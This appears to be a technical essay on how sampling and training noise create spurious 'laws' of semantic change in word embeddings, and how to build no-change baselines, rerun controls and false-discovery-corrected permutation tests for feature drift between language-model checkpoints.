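Here Δ is the rescaled change of word w from decade t to the next, f is the word's frequency, and d is its polysemy (how many senses it has). The constant β_t allows for more change in some decades than others, z_w allows for some words being generally more changeable than others, and ε is the remaining error. Across the languages and collections, β_f was between −1.24 and −0.30, and β_d was between 0.08 and 0.53.

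Hamilton and colleagues treated these coefficients as exponents, with the rate of change proportional to f^β_f × d^β_d. With an exponent of −0.30 for frequency, a word ten times as frequent as another would change half as fast. But they had rescaled the logged distances, so the exponent for the original distances is strictly the coefficient multiplied by the standard deviation of those logs.

Instead of counting senses in a dictionary, they measured polysemy with a network of each language's 10,000 most common words, leaving out the very commonest function words. Two words are linked in the network if they occur together more often than chance would predict. For each word, they calculated

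linked pairs among its neighbours / all pairs of its neighbours,

and treated a low share as a sign of many senses. *Postage* has a high share, because neighbours such as *mail* and *letter* also occur with each other. *Yet* and *still* have low shares because they occur in all sorts of unrelated contexts. The measure therefore captures variety of context more than number of senses, and Hamilton and colleagues acknowledge that it overrates words like *also*.

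The correlation between the polysemy score and frequency was also strong, between 0.45 and 0.8 depending on the collection. The law of innovation therefore depends on whether the regression separated their effects correctly.

Dubossarsky and others had proposed a third law in 2015, the *law of prototypicality*, under which words typical of their category change less. A robin is a more typical bird than a parrot, so *robin* should change less than *parrot*. The researchers measured typicality by how close a word's vector was to the centre of its cluster.

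### Text in which nothing could have changed

Two years before the Temporal Referencing study, Dubossarsky, Grossman and Weinshall (2017), in *Outta Control*, tested all three laws on text in which no word could have changed its meaning. They took 10 million five-word sequences from English fiction in Google Books for each year of the twentieth century and built two control conditions from them.

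For the first, they shuffled the sequences across decades, so that each "decade" contained an even mixture of text from the whole century. For the second, they drew 30 random samples of 10 million sequences from the 250 million for 1999 and measured the average distance between a word's vectors in different samples.

They built the vectors in three stages and checked each one. The first stage simply counts how often other words occur near the word. The second replaces each count with *positive pointwise mutual information* (PPMI), a measure of how much more often two words occur together than chance would predict:

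PPMI(w, c) = max(log [P(w, c) / (P(w) P(c))], 0).

The third compresses the PPMI vectors to 300 numbers by singular value decomposition (SVD) and rotates them onto one another with Procrustes. These are the correlations between distance and frequency in the text from 1999:

| Vectors | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Counts | −0.915 |
| PPMI | −0.295 |
| PPMI compressed by SVD | −0.793 |

Rare words seemed to change most even though all the text came from a single year. PPMI weighting weakened the pattern, but compressing the vectors with SVD brought it back. Dubossarsky and colleagues compared the vectors before and after compression and found that it distorted those of rare words more than those of frequent ones. They report similar results for word2vec, the method Hamilton and colleagues used to derive their laws.

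Across decades, the correlation was −0.748 in the genuine text and −0.747 in the shuffled text. In a regression like Hamilton and colleagues', frequency alone explained 67% of the variance in the genuine text and 56% in the shuffled text. The average distance between decades was larger in the genuine text, so the method detected some real change. But most of the apparent effect of frequency also appeared in the shuffled text, where there was no real change.

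The evidence for the law of innovation was no stronger. With frequency in the regression, the coefficient for polysemy was 0.43 in the genuine text and 0.40 in the shuffled text. When Dubossarsky and colleagues repeated the analysis on uncompressed PPMI vectors, the coefficient was 0.49 in the genuine text and −0.52 in the shuffled text. The sign can easily flip like this when two predictors are too closely correlated for a regression to separate their effects. Frequency and prototypicality together explained 65% of the variance in the genuine text and 60% in the shuffled text, so the third law also lost most of its support.

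### Why noise turns into distance

Dubossarsky and colleagues also proved that sampling alone produces a distance. Let x and y be an unchanged word's vectors from two independent samples of text, both scaled to length 1. The proof has three steps:

1. Because both vectors have length 1, ‖x − y‖² = 2 − 2cos(x, y), which is twice the cosine distance between them.
2. Because x and y are independent and have the same mean, the expected value of ‖x − y‖² is the variance of x plus the variance of y. This is 2V, where V is the sum of the variances of the vector's coordinates.
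3. The expected cosine distance is therefore V.

This result, the paper's first lemma, means that the expected distance is zero only if every sample gives the same vector. It applies to any vector, including a feature's direction.

Suppose a word occurs next to *tea* half the time and next to *coffee* the other half. If two samples of text each contain the word only once, their count vectors are equally likely to be identical or at right angles, so the expected cosine distance is 0.5. With two occurrences per sample it is 0.27, and with a hundred it is about 0.01, although the word's meaning is the same in all three cases.

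Two further lemmas show that, for count vectors in general, the expected distance falls as a word becomes more frequent, as in this example. Under certain conditions, it also rises with the number of separate meanings, roughly because the same number of occurrences are spread over more context words. Sampling can therefore produce both of Hamilton and colleagues' laws in count vectors, even if no word changes meaning.

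### The same error in a feature's direction

Researchers often estimate a feature's direction by averaging activations over examples of the concept. Suppose the true direction φ has length 1, and each example's activation is φ plus noise with a total variance of 100. In a model with 1,152-dimensional activations, the noise has a standard deviation of only about 0.3 per dimension.

The average over n examples is φ plus an error whose expected squared length is 100/n. Now take two such averages from separate sets of examples. Their errors are independent, so the expected dot product of the two averages is 1, the squared length of φ. Each average has an expected squared length of 1 + 100/n. If the noise is spread over many dimensions, the cosine similarity between the two is therefore roughly

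1 / (1 + 100/n).

In a test set of a million tokens, a feature that fires on 0.01% of tokens has 100 examples, and one that fires on 1% has 10,000. Even if neither feature has changed, the similarity for the rarer one is 0.5, so its apparent drift is also about 0.5. The apparent drift for the more common one is about 0.01.

When n is much larger than 100, the apparent drift is close to 100/n. A graph of drift against firing frequency would then show a power law with an exponent near −1, and researchers could easily mistake this for a law of conformity for features.

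A feature's apparent drift also increases if it has several triggers that produce different activations, because those differences add to the variance. Raising the variance from 100 to 200 increases the apparent drift at 100 examples from 0.50 to 0.67, so features with more triggers would seem to change faster, as in the law of innovation.

*On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (Wenkmann and Garreau, 2025) provides some evidence that real directions behave this way. A concept activation vector is a direction that separates examples of a concept from randomly chosen examples. Wenkmann and Garreau found, both in theory and on several datasets, that the vector's variance falls roughly as 1/N, where N is the number of random examples. They varied only the random examples, not the examples of the concept, but error from the concept examples arises in the same way.

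The error depends on the ratio of the noise variance to the squared length of the signal. This ratio was 100 in the calculation above, but it can be far smaller. Tang and colleagues measured a distance of 0.0141 between two estimates from 50 images each, which implies a ratio of about 0.7. A likely reason is that all images share a large component of the activations, which dominates the average. Subtracting this component makes the direction more specific to the concept, but it also shortens the signal without removing the noise, so the ratio goes up.

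A high number of firings can also make the evidence seem stronger than it is. A feature for a particular court case might fire 500 times in one long document. Those activations resemble one another more than activations from 500 documents would, so they contain less information about how the feature behaves elsewhere.

### How much identical inputs help

If both averages come from the same texts, they share much of their error, which cancels out when they are compared. For example, if an update changes nothing, the activations are identical and the measured drift is exactly zero for every feature, however rare.

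A real update alters the activations somewhat. Let ρ be the correlation between an example's noise at the first checkpoint and its noise at the second. The expected dot product of the two averages rises from 1 to 1 + 100ρ/n, and the apparent drift becomes roughly

(1 − ρ) × 100 / (n + 100).

With ρ = 0.96, for example:

| Examples of the feature | Apparent drift, separate texts | Apparent drift, same texts |
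|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.80 | 0.032 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.020 |
| 1,000 | 0.09 | 0.004 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.0004 |

Using the same texts makes the error 25 times smaller in every row, so a feature with 100 examples still seems to drift about 50 times as far as one with 10,000. This hardly matters to someone looking for a drift of 0.3. But after light fine-tuning, most real changes may be small, and a list of the features that drifted most could be mostly rare ones.

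Using identical texts also doesn't reduce the measurement error that comes from training a new SAE or probe for each checkpoint, since each training run still adds its own randomness.

A frozen dictionary avoids the problem for directions, which can't move, but its activations can still favour common features. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026), a study of TopK SAEs, reports that rare features, when active, are often close to the cut-off below which the SAE sets units to zero. Paraphrasing a text shifted the activations slightly, often enough to push a rare feature below the cut-off, while common features were more stable. The study changed the text and not the model, but a small shift caused by fine-tuning could have the same effect. A rare feature would then seem to have stopped responding to some inputs, even though it had only fallen below other units in the ranking.

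### How much of the law of conformity survives

Hamilton and colleagues anticipated part of this criticism in their original paper. They pointed out that frequent words have less sampling noise, which makes their SVD vectors look more stable whether or not their meanings are. So they based the laws on word2vec, arguing that it avoids the problem if each decade's training starts from the previous decade's vectors. A rare word then stays close to its old position unless the new text moves it. They added that the bias might run the other way, because frequent words get more training updates and so more chances to move.

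Starting from the old vectors would reduce random movement, but the comparison would still be biased. If rare words move less because they receive fewer updates, their stability is an artefact too, as their earlier instability was. Dubossarsky and colleagues' word2vec result doesn't settle the question, because they don't say whether they trained those vectors in sequence.

If each checkpoint's SAE starts from the previous one, as in Xu and colleagues' study, a unit that rarely fires gets few updates and may keep its old direction even if the model's feature has moved. Training each SAE from scratch has the opposite bias, so rare features may seem to vanish.

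Rettenmeier (2020), in *Word Embeddings*, tried to reduce the noise directly. The data were 20 decades of COHA, and the control pooled all the texts and split them at random into 20 batches. For each decade and each batch, Rettenmeier trained 32 embeddings on the same texts in different orders, rotated them onto one another and averaged them. The table gives the share of the variance in words' apparent change that frequency explained:

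| Embedding | Genuine decades, one run | Random batches, one run | Genuine decades, 32 runs | Random batches, 32 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| word2vec | 30% | 7% | 31% | 0% |
| GloVe | 61% | 45% | 62% | 25% |
| fastText | 20% | 11% | 35% | 8% |

Averaging removed much of the effect from the random batches but did not weaken it in the real decades. Rettenmeier concludes that the law of conformity holds for American English between 1800 and 2000, with β_f between −0.75 and −0.58.

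This is the best evidence for the law, but it has two weaknesses. Averaging over runs removes the randomness of training but not of sampling, because all 32 runs use the same texts. That may be why frequency still explains 25% of the variance for GloVe in the random batches. The word2vec figures are also hard to reconcile with those of Dubossarsky and colleagues, who report a strong effect of frequency in the text from 1999. Rettenmeier found only a small effect in the random batches, even with a single run. Details of the training may explain the difference.

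Rettenmeier compares the gaps of 27 to 37 percentage points between genuine and random text with an 8-point gap in the earlier study by Dubossarsky and colleagues. But that 8-point gap is for frequency and polysemy together, and the gap they found for frequency alone was 11 points.

Dubossarsky and colleagues think that frequency probably plays a small role in semantic change. Their results with PPMI vectors support this, since frequency explained 8% of the variance in the genuine text and none in the shuffled text. The nearly equal correlations of −0.748 and −0.747 are also compatible with a real effect. If real change were unrelated to frequency, adding it to the noise would normally have weakened the correlation in the genuine text.

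Even the remaining gap might partly be noise. Most of a rare word's occurrences in one decade may come from a handful of novels, and those in the next decade from a different handful. Shuffling five-word sequences spreads the novels' contents over the century, so the control probably has less sampling noise than the genuine text, particularly for rare words.

Other studies have found the same correlation without settling its cause. *Words are Malleable* (2017) compared the speeches of Labour and Conservative politicians in the British parliament under Margaret Thatcher, and reports that the law of conformity "strongly holds" between the two parties, even though the speeches date from the same period. Rare words may really differ more between parties, but sampling noise would produce the same result. *Evolution of Part-of-Speech in Classical Chinese* (2020) found that rarer words had changed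 more between Classical and Modern Chinese, but left the law an open question because of this artefact.

### Is there a law of conformity for features?

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have tested whether rare features drift more during fine-tuning while also checking for the same pattern where nothing has changed. In the closest result, Stecher and colleagues found that features that fire broadly survived training far more often than narrow ones. They studied pretraining, with a new SAE at each checkpoint. Their samples were also small, and the rarest features fired only about 100 times each.

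Comparing SAEs trained on one unchanged model shows how much of such a pattern could be noise, as the text from 1999 did for words. In *Position*, Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) found that features which fire more often match better between independently trained SAEs. Gerasimov and colleagues found the same in SAEs they trained on GPT-2, where stable units fired on 0.44% of tokens on average and unstable ones on 0.18%.

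Firing frequency turned out to be a weak predictor for individual units, though. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* describes an attempt to predict which units of an SAE would reappear in two others trained with different seeds. These are the AUCs for Pythia-70M:

| Predictor | AUC |
|---|---|
| Firing frequency | 0.610 |
| Average activation when firing | 0.780 |
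| Contribution to the reconstruction when firing | 0.802 |
| Similarity to the ten nearest units in the same SAE | 0.816 |
| All of these, with two measurements of the encoder | 0.869 |

In GPT-2 small, firing frequency did no better than chance, with an AUC of 0.494. Gerasimov and colleagues studied the same model but measured something different, which may be why their result seems to contradict this one. A few very common units can raise an average without much affecting a ranking. The AUCs also exclude units that fired fewer than 100 times in 1.31 million tokens, for which sampling noise should be worst.

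The best single predictor of whether a unit would reappear was how crowded its part of the dictionary was. Units with many similar neighbours were more likely to reappear than isolated ones, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. The matched units also fired on the same tokens, with a median correlation of 0.90, while the second-best matches had almost no correlation. This suggests that crowded units didn't match more often just because they had more candidates nearby. Researchers who compare checkpoints with separate SAEs therefore can't remove the artefact by accounting for firing frequency alone.

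Token embeddings provide a more direct comparison because they are part of the model, not estimates from samples. In *Projected Autoregression*, Naparstek (2026) retrained GPT-2's embeddings for 600,000 steps as part of a model that predicts a vector and then looks up the nearest token. Tokens for years and common function words such as *the* and *of* hardly moved, while punctuation marks and rare symbols moved a lot. Some of the movement seems to reflect meaning. For example, *Python* moved away from other programming languages such as *Java* and towards *Emacs* and *Unix*.

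The contrast between *the* and rare symbols looks like conformity, but punctuation doesn't fit, because commas and full stops are among the most frequent tokens in any text. Naparstek describes the pattern without measuring its relation to frequency or comparing it with a control. The training method may also have contributed. It pushed the model's predictions away from tokens chosen partly at random from the whole vocabulary, so a rare symbol was a wrong answer far more often than a right one, and that alone could move its embedding. Papadimitriou and Prince observed that rare technical nouns moved closest to their plurals late in training. This is also suggestive, but nobody has compared those nouns with common ones under matched conditions.

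Fine-tuning might even reverse the law of conformity. *How COVID-19 Is Changing Our Language* compared an embedding trained on general Twitter posts from before the pandemic with one trained on posts about it. Words frequent in the general posts had changed less, in line with the law, but it also found that words frequent in the pandemic posts had changed more. The two results are compatible because the first concerns frequency in the old data and the second concerns frequency in the new data.

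In a fine-tuned model, how often a feature fires on ordinary text and how often it fires on the fine-tuning data are also both relevant. A feature for drug dosages may be rare in ordinary text but fire often during training on medical questions, so it can change many times. A feature for cricket scores is also rare in ordinary text, but it may never fire during that training. If rarity itself caused drift, both features should drift, but if exposure to the new data caused it, only the dosage feature should. In that case, a large drift in the cricket feature would more likely be noise.

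## Building a no-change baseline and testing thousands of features

When a developer compares two checkpoints of a language model, much of the noise comes from training the model and from the tools that measure it, so the developer needs control conditions that repeat those steps. The apparent drift in a control condition is its *noise floor*. The linguists' control of shuffling texts across decades doesn't carry over directly, because both checkpoints already process the same texts.

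### A ladder of controls

The controls in this table run roughly from the cheapest to the most expensive:

| Control | What differs between the two sides | Source of noise |
|---|---|---|
| Same checkpoint, run twice | Nothing, or only the hardware | Rounding |
| Same checkpoint, new sample of texts | The texts | Sampling |
| Same checkpoint, re-seeded SAE | The SAE's random starting values | Training the SAE |
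| Same fine-tune, other seeds | The fine-tune's starting values and the order of its data | Training the model |
| Harmless fine-tune of equal size | The subject of the training data | The ordinary effects of any fine-tune |

Running one checkpoint twice on the same texts and hardware often gives a drift of exactly zero. In *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry*, Chen, Le and colleagues (2026) compared models by looking at which SAE units tend to be active together. When they ran the same checkpoint on two types of GPU, the results differed by 0.030 to 0.037 on a scale from 0 to 1, about as much as those of two separately fine-tuned models. The likely cause is that the GPUs round numbers differently, which pushes some units across a cut-off. All the checkpoints in a comparison should therefore run on the same type of GPU.

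Drawing a new sample of texts shows how much a score depends on the examples. If the real comparison uses identical texts for both checkpoints, the resampling should too, because much of the error then cancels. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) measured a related kind of noise by running a standard suite of SAE tests five times on one SAE, changing only the random seed of the tests. The standard deviation ranged from 0.1% to 39% of the average score, depending on the test. Chanin's rule is to ignore a difference between two single scores unless it exceeds about 3.93 times the standard deviation of five repeats. For one accuracy test with a standard deviation of 0.002, the difference had to be at least 0.008.

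A re-seeded SAE is most important as a baseline when a researcher trains a new SAE for each checkpoint, because two SAEs trained with different seeds match poorly even when the model hasn't changed. The seed can also affect which SAE looks best. Chanin trained four variants of one SAE design with three seeds each, and on nine test settings a different variant came first with each seed.

Repeating the fine-tune shows how much the outcome of training depends on chance. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned a model three times to reason in Greek, with the same data and settings but different seeds. The average test scores were 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. That range of 7.7 points was larger than any effect they had measured from changing the data or the training recipe. They calculate that reliably detecting their largest effect, 6.3 points, would take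 about 11 runs of each version.

The low score looks more like an occasional failure than ordinary scatter. If one run in three fails like this, there is about a 20% chance that none of four reruns would show it. The noise also depends on what is measured. The model reasoned almost entirely in Greek in all three runs, even though one scored low, so a noise floor for one measure can't be assumed to hold for another.

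A harmless fine-tune uses the same training method, number of steps and learning rate as the real update, but on data unrelated to the concepts under study. If the real update used medical questions, the control could use recipes. Kirouane and Petrocheilos ran a similar control for reinforcement learning, with random rewards. The share of answers that skipped the requested format fell from 24% to 2.5% with real rewards and stayed flat with random ones, so the improvement came from the real rewards rather than from additional training alone.

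The right control depends on the claim. A team that wants to know whether training on medical questions changes a feature needs to repeat the training, because the result of one run may be due to chance. But a team whose monitor has failed on its deployed checkpoint doesn't need to reproduce the failure in other runs. For that team, differences between runs are real differences between models, and only measurement error counts as noise.

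### Why comparing a model with itself proves little

*MENTIS* (Saha, Raina and colleagues, 2026) compared instruction-tuned models from four families with versions trained further on preference data. It measured *torsion*, which is roughly how much a model's internal representation turns from one layer to the next. Torsion was about 0.97 to 0.99 before preference training, which changed it by 0.002 to 0.008. Comparing a model with itself gave a difference below 0.0001.

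Saha and colleagues conclude that neither numerical instability nor "trivial checkpoint variation" explains the shifts. Their control supports only the claim about numerical instability. It involves no training, so almost any fine-tune would produce larger shifts, even one on an unrelated topic such as recipes. They also had only one pair of checkpoints per family, so they could not tell how much two runs of the same preference training would differ.

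Chen and colleagues' results show that a same-model control can be misleading. On one type of GPU, comparing a checkpoint with itself gave a distance of exactly zero. Their five reinforcement learning runs were 0.0338 to 0.0386 from the original model, so all five would easily exceed that baseline. But the runs were also 0.0354 to 0.0394 from one another, so they were no farther from the original than from each other.

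Some of Saha and colleagues' findings depend less on the control. For example, torsion shifted more on safe prompts than on unsafe ones (0.0059 versus 0.0042 in OLMo 2). Numerical noise far below 0.0001 can't explain that gap. Nobody has checked whether the gap would appear again in a rerun, but it went in the same direction in all four model families, so chance is a less likely explanation.

### A fine-tune measured against its own reruns

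Chen and colleagues built their baseline from repeated fine-tunes. They trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, to call software tools, and measured the distance between any two versions in four steps:

1. Run 500 ordinary texts through the model and record the SAE activations at the last token in layers 14 and 22. The SAEs come from the original model and stay frozen.
2. Pair every unit in layer 14 with every unit in layer 22, multiply their activations, and average the products over the texts.
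3. Keep the 10,000 pairs with the highest averages.
4. Calculate D = 1 − (pairs on both models' lists / pairs on either list).

For supervised fine-tuning, they trained four LoRA versions on the same 900 examples for 29 steps. Each run had a different seed, which changed both the starting values of the LoRA weights and the order of the examples. The four runs make six pairs, and the *band* is the range of distances between the two runs in each pair. A fine-tuned model counts as outside the band if it is farther from the original than any two runs are from each other.

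They did the same for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, and for GRPO, a reinforcement learning method:

| Training | Distance between reruns | Distance from the original model | Models outside the band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning, 29 steps | 0.0344–0.0381 | 0.0571–0.0615 | 5 of 5 |
| DPO, 12 steps | 0.0298–0.0325 | 0.0317–0.0336 | 3 of 4 |
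| DPO, 29 steps | 0.0303–0.0334 | 0.0317–0.0356 | 1 of 4 |
| DPO, 60 steps | 0.0294–0.0329 | 0.0317–0.0367 | 3 of 4 |
| GRPO, 100–300 steps | 0.0354–0.0394 | 0.0338–0.0386 | 0 of 5 |

The fifth supervised model is an earlier run that Chen and colleagues wanted to test. They summarise its result with a z-score,

z = (overlap with the original − average overlap between reruns) / standard deviation of the overlap between reruns,

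where overlap is 1 − D. The result was −17.8, and the five models ranged from −19.0 to −15.8. An earlier version of the paper gave −19.9, but it compared results from different types of GPU.

The finding for supervised fine-tuning is solid. It held in Llama 3.1 8B, where the four runs were 0.0442 to 0.0452 from the original and at most 0.0257 from one another. It also held when Chen and colleagues trained all the weights of Qwen3-1.7B instead of using LoRA. Even so, two runs of the same fine-tune differ by more than half the distance that a single comparison would attribute to fine-tuning.

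An SAE with random directions detected the change about as well as the trained SAE (z-scores of −16.4 and −15.9, respectively, both measured against the GRPO runs). The result therefore doesn't depend on the features the SAE had learned. It is evidence that the activations changed, but it doesn't show that the model computes anything differently. In a separate intervention experiment, Chen and colleagues found no consistent sign of a new mechanism.

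The DPO results show why borderline cases need caution. In the first version of the paper, the number of models outside the band rose from 0 to 2 to 4 with more training, which looked like a growing effect. When the measurements were repeated on a single type of GPU, the counts were 3, 1 and 3, and the paper withdrew the claim. The average distance from the original had hardly changed, at 0.0327, 0.0329 and 0.0342.

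Nearly all the small distances in the Qwen experiments are between 0.03 and 0.04, including the distance between one checkpoint's results on two types of GPU. This suggests that almost any disturbance, even rounding, reshuffles a similar number of pairs near the 10,000-pair cut-off. If so, the measure can't detect changes much smaller than this reshuffling. Such changes can matter. The distances for the GRPO runs stayed between 0.03 and 0.04, but tool-calling accuracy rose from 53% to about 89% in the one run that Chen and colleagues tested.

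### How much a few reruns can establish

A z-score of −17.8 would normally imply an astronomically small probability, but here it rests on only four runs. Chen and colleagues prove a limit on what k reruns can show. Suppose that the original model were just another run. Any of the k + 1 models could then be the odd one out, so the chance that the original is farther from every run than any two runs are from each other is at most

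1 / (k + 1).

The p-value therefore can't fall below 0.2 with four reruns, however large the distance. Reaching 0.05 takes at least 19 reruns. Chen and colleagues later trained 20, and each was farther from the original than any two reruns were from each other (190 pairs), which gives p ≤ 1/21.

Comparing two kinds of training takes fewer runs. At 29 steps, all four supervised models had moved farther from the original than any of the four DPO models. If the training method made no difference, a complete separation in either direction would occur in 2 of the 70 ways to divide eight runs into two groups of four, so p = 1/35. The two recipes also differed in their data and learning rate, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training objective.

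The limit assumes that the original model is interchangeable with its descendants, which isn't strictly true, because every run starts from it. Suppose each run adds a shared shift of length c and its own random shift of length e to a feature's direction, with all the shifts at right angles to one another. The squared distance from the original to a run is then c² + e², while the squared distance between two runs is 2e². The original lies outside the band only if c is greater than e, so a real change that occurs in every run can stay hidden. Averaging the changes over several runs makes it easier to find, because the shared part remains while the random parts shrink.

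A z-score can also mislead if the baseline runs vary too little. Chen and colleagues reported a value of −30.7 for a different measure of similarity, then withdrew it because the standard deviation between runs was 0.000046 and they had stored the similarities to only four decimal places. Dividing by such a small number made rounding error look like a huge effect.

### Using a baseline from another kind of training

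Chen and colleagues warn against a "borrowed null", which means judging one kind of training against reruns of another. The mistake would have made little difference to their main result, because the two bands happen to have similar widths. Supervised fine-tuning would have scored −19.8 against the GRPO band, instead of −17.8.

In other cases, the training method used for the baseline reruns can matter a great deal. Reruns that trained all the weights were 0.095 to 0.126 apart, about three times as far apart as the LoRA reruns. If full training moved a model by 0.10, the change would look extraordinary next to the LoRA band, even though two full-training runs can differ by that much.

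Even reruns of the right method can leave out part of the noise. The main DPO runs used the same order of examples for every seed. When Chen and colleagues shuffled the order as well, the standard deviation rose from 0.0012 to 0.0019, and the number of 29-step models outside the band fell from one to zero. Even with the same seed, data and machine, two DPO runs diverged after matching for five steps.

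Outside researchers often can't build a proper baseline because developers usually release only one checkpoint for each stage of training. For Tulu 3, an open family of models, Chen and colleagues found only two comparable reinforcement learning runs, and those used different methods. The strongest result a single pair could give was p ≤ 1/3, so they treated the comparison as a rough check.

### Permutation tests

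The Chen study tests one number for a whole model, but a researcher who wants a list of changed features has to run thousands of tests. Liu, Medlar and Głowacka (2021) dealt with the same problem for words in *Statistically Significant Detection of Semantic Shifts using Contextual Word Embeddings*.

They used BERT to produce a vector for every occurrence of a word, averaged the vectors for each period, and measured the cosine distance between the averages. In posts by Liverpool football fans, *shovel* appeared 5 times in 2011–2013 and 35 times in 2017, and the distance was 0.104. To find out whether chance could explain it, they used a *permutation test*:

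1. Pool the 40 vectors and ignore their dates.
2. Label 5 of them at random as early and the other 35 as late.
3. Average each group and measure the distance again.
4. Repeat this many times, and take the share of random distances that are at least as large as the real one. This share is the p-value.

The p-value for *shovel* was 0.0212, below the usual threshold of 0.05. The random groups also contain 5 and 35 occurrences, so the test, unlike a fixed cut-off on distance, accounts for the noisier averages of rare words.

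Liu and colleagues tested 97 words, however, and with that many tests some p-values will be low by chance. They corrected for this with a procedure that Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg published in 1995. It limits the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of flagged items that have not changed. Sort the m p-values from smallest to largest, choose a rate α, and find the largest rank k for which

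p₍ₖ₎ ≤ kα/m.

The procedure then flags the k items with the smallest p-values. Multiplying a p-value by m/k gives its corrected value (with an adjustment that keeps the corrected values in order). The corrected value for *shovel* was 0.0605, so the word was no longer significant. That value corresponds to a rank of 34 among the 97.

To measure how well the correction works, Liu and colleagues built ten artificial datasets of about 31,000 words each and altered 500 of the words in each one. With the correction, the method flagged between 177 and 189 words per dataset, and at least 96% of the top 177 were words they had altered. The usual alternative, ignoring words below a minimum frequency, had a precision as low as 86% for its top 177, even though they chose the minimum in hindsight to give the best results. The corrected method missed roughly two thirds of the altered words, but many of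 the alterations were tiny, and some added only a single occurrence.

The football posts were a harder case. After the correction, 30 of the 97 words were significant, and 5 of those were words for which human annotators had found no shift in meaning. That is one in six, compared with the intended one in twenty. The test may have detected changes in how people used those words, which can happen without any change in meaning.

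### The numbers for 16,384 features

Suppose a researcher tests each of an SAE's 16,384 features for change after an update that changed none of them. At a threshold of p < 0.05, about 819 will look significant. If 200 features changed instead and the test finds them all, about 1,009 will look significant, and 80% of those will be false positives.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure can fix this only if the p-values are precise enough. With 1,000 permutations, the smallest possible p-value is about 0.001. The procedure flags features at that value only if their number k satisfies

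0.001 ≤ k × 0.05 / 16,384,

which means that k must be at least 328. The 200 changed features would reach the minimum, along with about 16 others by chance, but 216 is too few. The procedure would flag nothing, and the researcher might wrongly conclude that no feature had changed.

With 10,000 permutations, features can survive the correction if at least 33 of them reach the minimum p-value. With far more permutations, the final list would contain about 210 features, of which about 10 (5%) would be false alarms. For a single changed feature to survive on its own, the test needs at least 327,679 permutations. Liu and colleagues saved computing time by starting with 1,000 permutations for each word, increasing to 10,000 if the p-value was below 0.05 and to 100,000 if it was below 0.005.

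Running more permutations takes little compute, because they only reuse activations already recorded. Rerunning a fine-tune more times takes far more, and the same arithmetic applies to the number of reruns.

### Features that move together

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their correction assumes independent tests, while the uses of different words are related. Features are related too, since those for *Monday* and *Tuesday* probably respond to many of the same texts, so an unlucky sample will affect both. The guarantee still holds for some kinds of positive dependence. A stricter version that Benjamini and Daniel Yekutieli published in 2001 works for any dependence, but it divides α by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m, which is about 10.3 for 16,384 features.

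Even when the guarantee holds, dependence between features makes the number of false alarms erratic. Suppose the 16,384 features form about 41 groups of 400, and the features in each group always move together. With 1,000 permutations and no real change, there is about a 4% chance that one group reaches the minimum p-value. The whole group then survives the correction, because 400 is more than the 328 features needed, and the list contains 400 false alarms, probably with a convincing common theme. The list is empty in the other 96% of comparisons.

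As a check, a researcher can relabel the texts in the same way for every feature, which preserves the relations between features, and count how many features exceed a given drift in each relabelled dataset. If 400 features exceed it in the real data, but 400 or more also do so in one of 25 relabelled datasets, the count is weak evidence of change. The researcher should relabel whole documents rather than individual tokens, because tokens from the same document are not independent.

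### Any difference or an unusual one

A permutation test checks whether two sets of activations differ at all. When both checkpoints process the same texts, the natural version is to swap the two models' activations on randomly chosen texts and recalculate the drift. If the models were equivalent, the swaps would make no systematic difference to it.

Almost any fine-tune changes a model at least slightly. Suppose an update raises a feature's average activation from 2.00 to 2.01, and the change varies between texts with a standard deviation of 0.1. With 100 texts, the standard error is 0.01, and a significance test will probably miss the change. With 10,000 texts, the standard error is 0.001, so the change is ten standard errors from zero and highly significant, even though the feature is only 0.5% stronger.

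Liu and colleagues had this problem with frequent words. In some of their data, words occurred thousands of times in each period, and almost all of them showed statistically significant change. To make the test informative, they kept only 5% to 20% of the texts. This works, but it makes significance depend on how much data the researcher discards. The false discovery correction doesn't help either, because the features really did change, though by amounts too small to matter.

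Comparing an update with repeated, harmless fine-tunes is more useful because it shows whether a feature changed by an unusual amount. If four fine-tunes on recipes each strengthen a feature for drug dosages by about 0.5%, then a 0.5% increase after training on medical questions needs no special explanation, but a 20% increase does. This comparison works well alongside a permutation test, which shows whether there is enough data to measure the feature's drift.

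### Pooling features when there are few control runs

A handful of control runs isn't enough to test each feature separately. With four harmless fine-tunes, the smallest possible p-value is 1/5, which is too large for any feature to be significant after correcting for 16,384 tests.

One solution is to pool similar features. Because rare features have noisier drift scores, a researcher can sort the features by firing frequency and divide them into, say, 20 bands of about 819. Four harmless fine-tunes then give 3,276 control drifts in each band. A feature's p-value is

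(1 + number of control drifts in its band at least as large as its own) / 3,277.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure now flags features at the smallest p-value if at least 100 of them reach it. Merging the bands would lower the required number of features further, but it would also compare common features with rare ones, and the rare ones would dominate the list again.

Pooling treats all the features in a band as equally noisy, but *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* found that firing frequency only weakly predicted stability. A researcher could also define the bands using better predictors, such as average activation, but each band would then contain fewer features.

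Pooling also doesn't add training runs. The 3,276 control drifts come from only four runs, and if all four happened to produce unusually little drift, the whole baseline would be too low. A simple check is to treat one harmless fine-tune as the real update and test it against the other three. If this regularly produces a long list of changed features, the baseline is too narrow, and the list for the real update should be given little weight.

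### Long series of checkpoints

Developers sometimes save dozens of checkpoints during training and want to know when a feature changed. Kulkarni and colleagues designed a test for the corresponding question about words, using 21 snapshots of Google Books at five-year intervals. It has four steps:

1. At each snapshot, measure every word's distance from its position in the first one. Subtract the average over all words and divide by the spread, which gives a z-score.
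2. For each possible date, subtract the word's average z-score up to that date from its average afterwards.
3. Shuffle the order of the word's z-scores, typically 1,000 times, and calculate how often the shuffled series gives a larger difference. This is the p-value for that date.
4. Consider only dates at which the z-score is at least 1.75, and choose the one with the lowest p-value.

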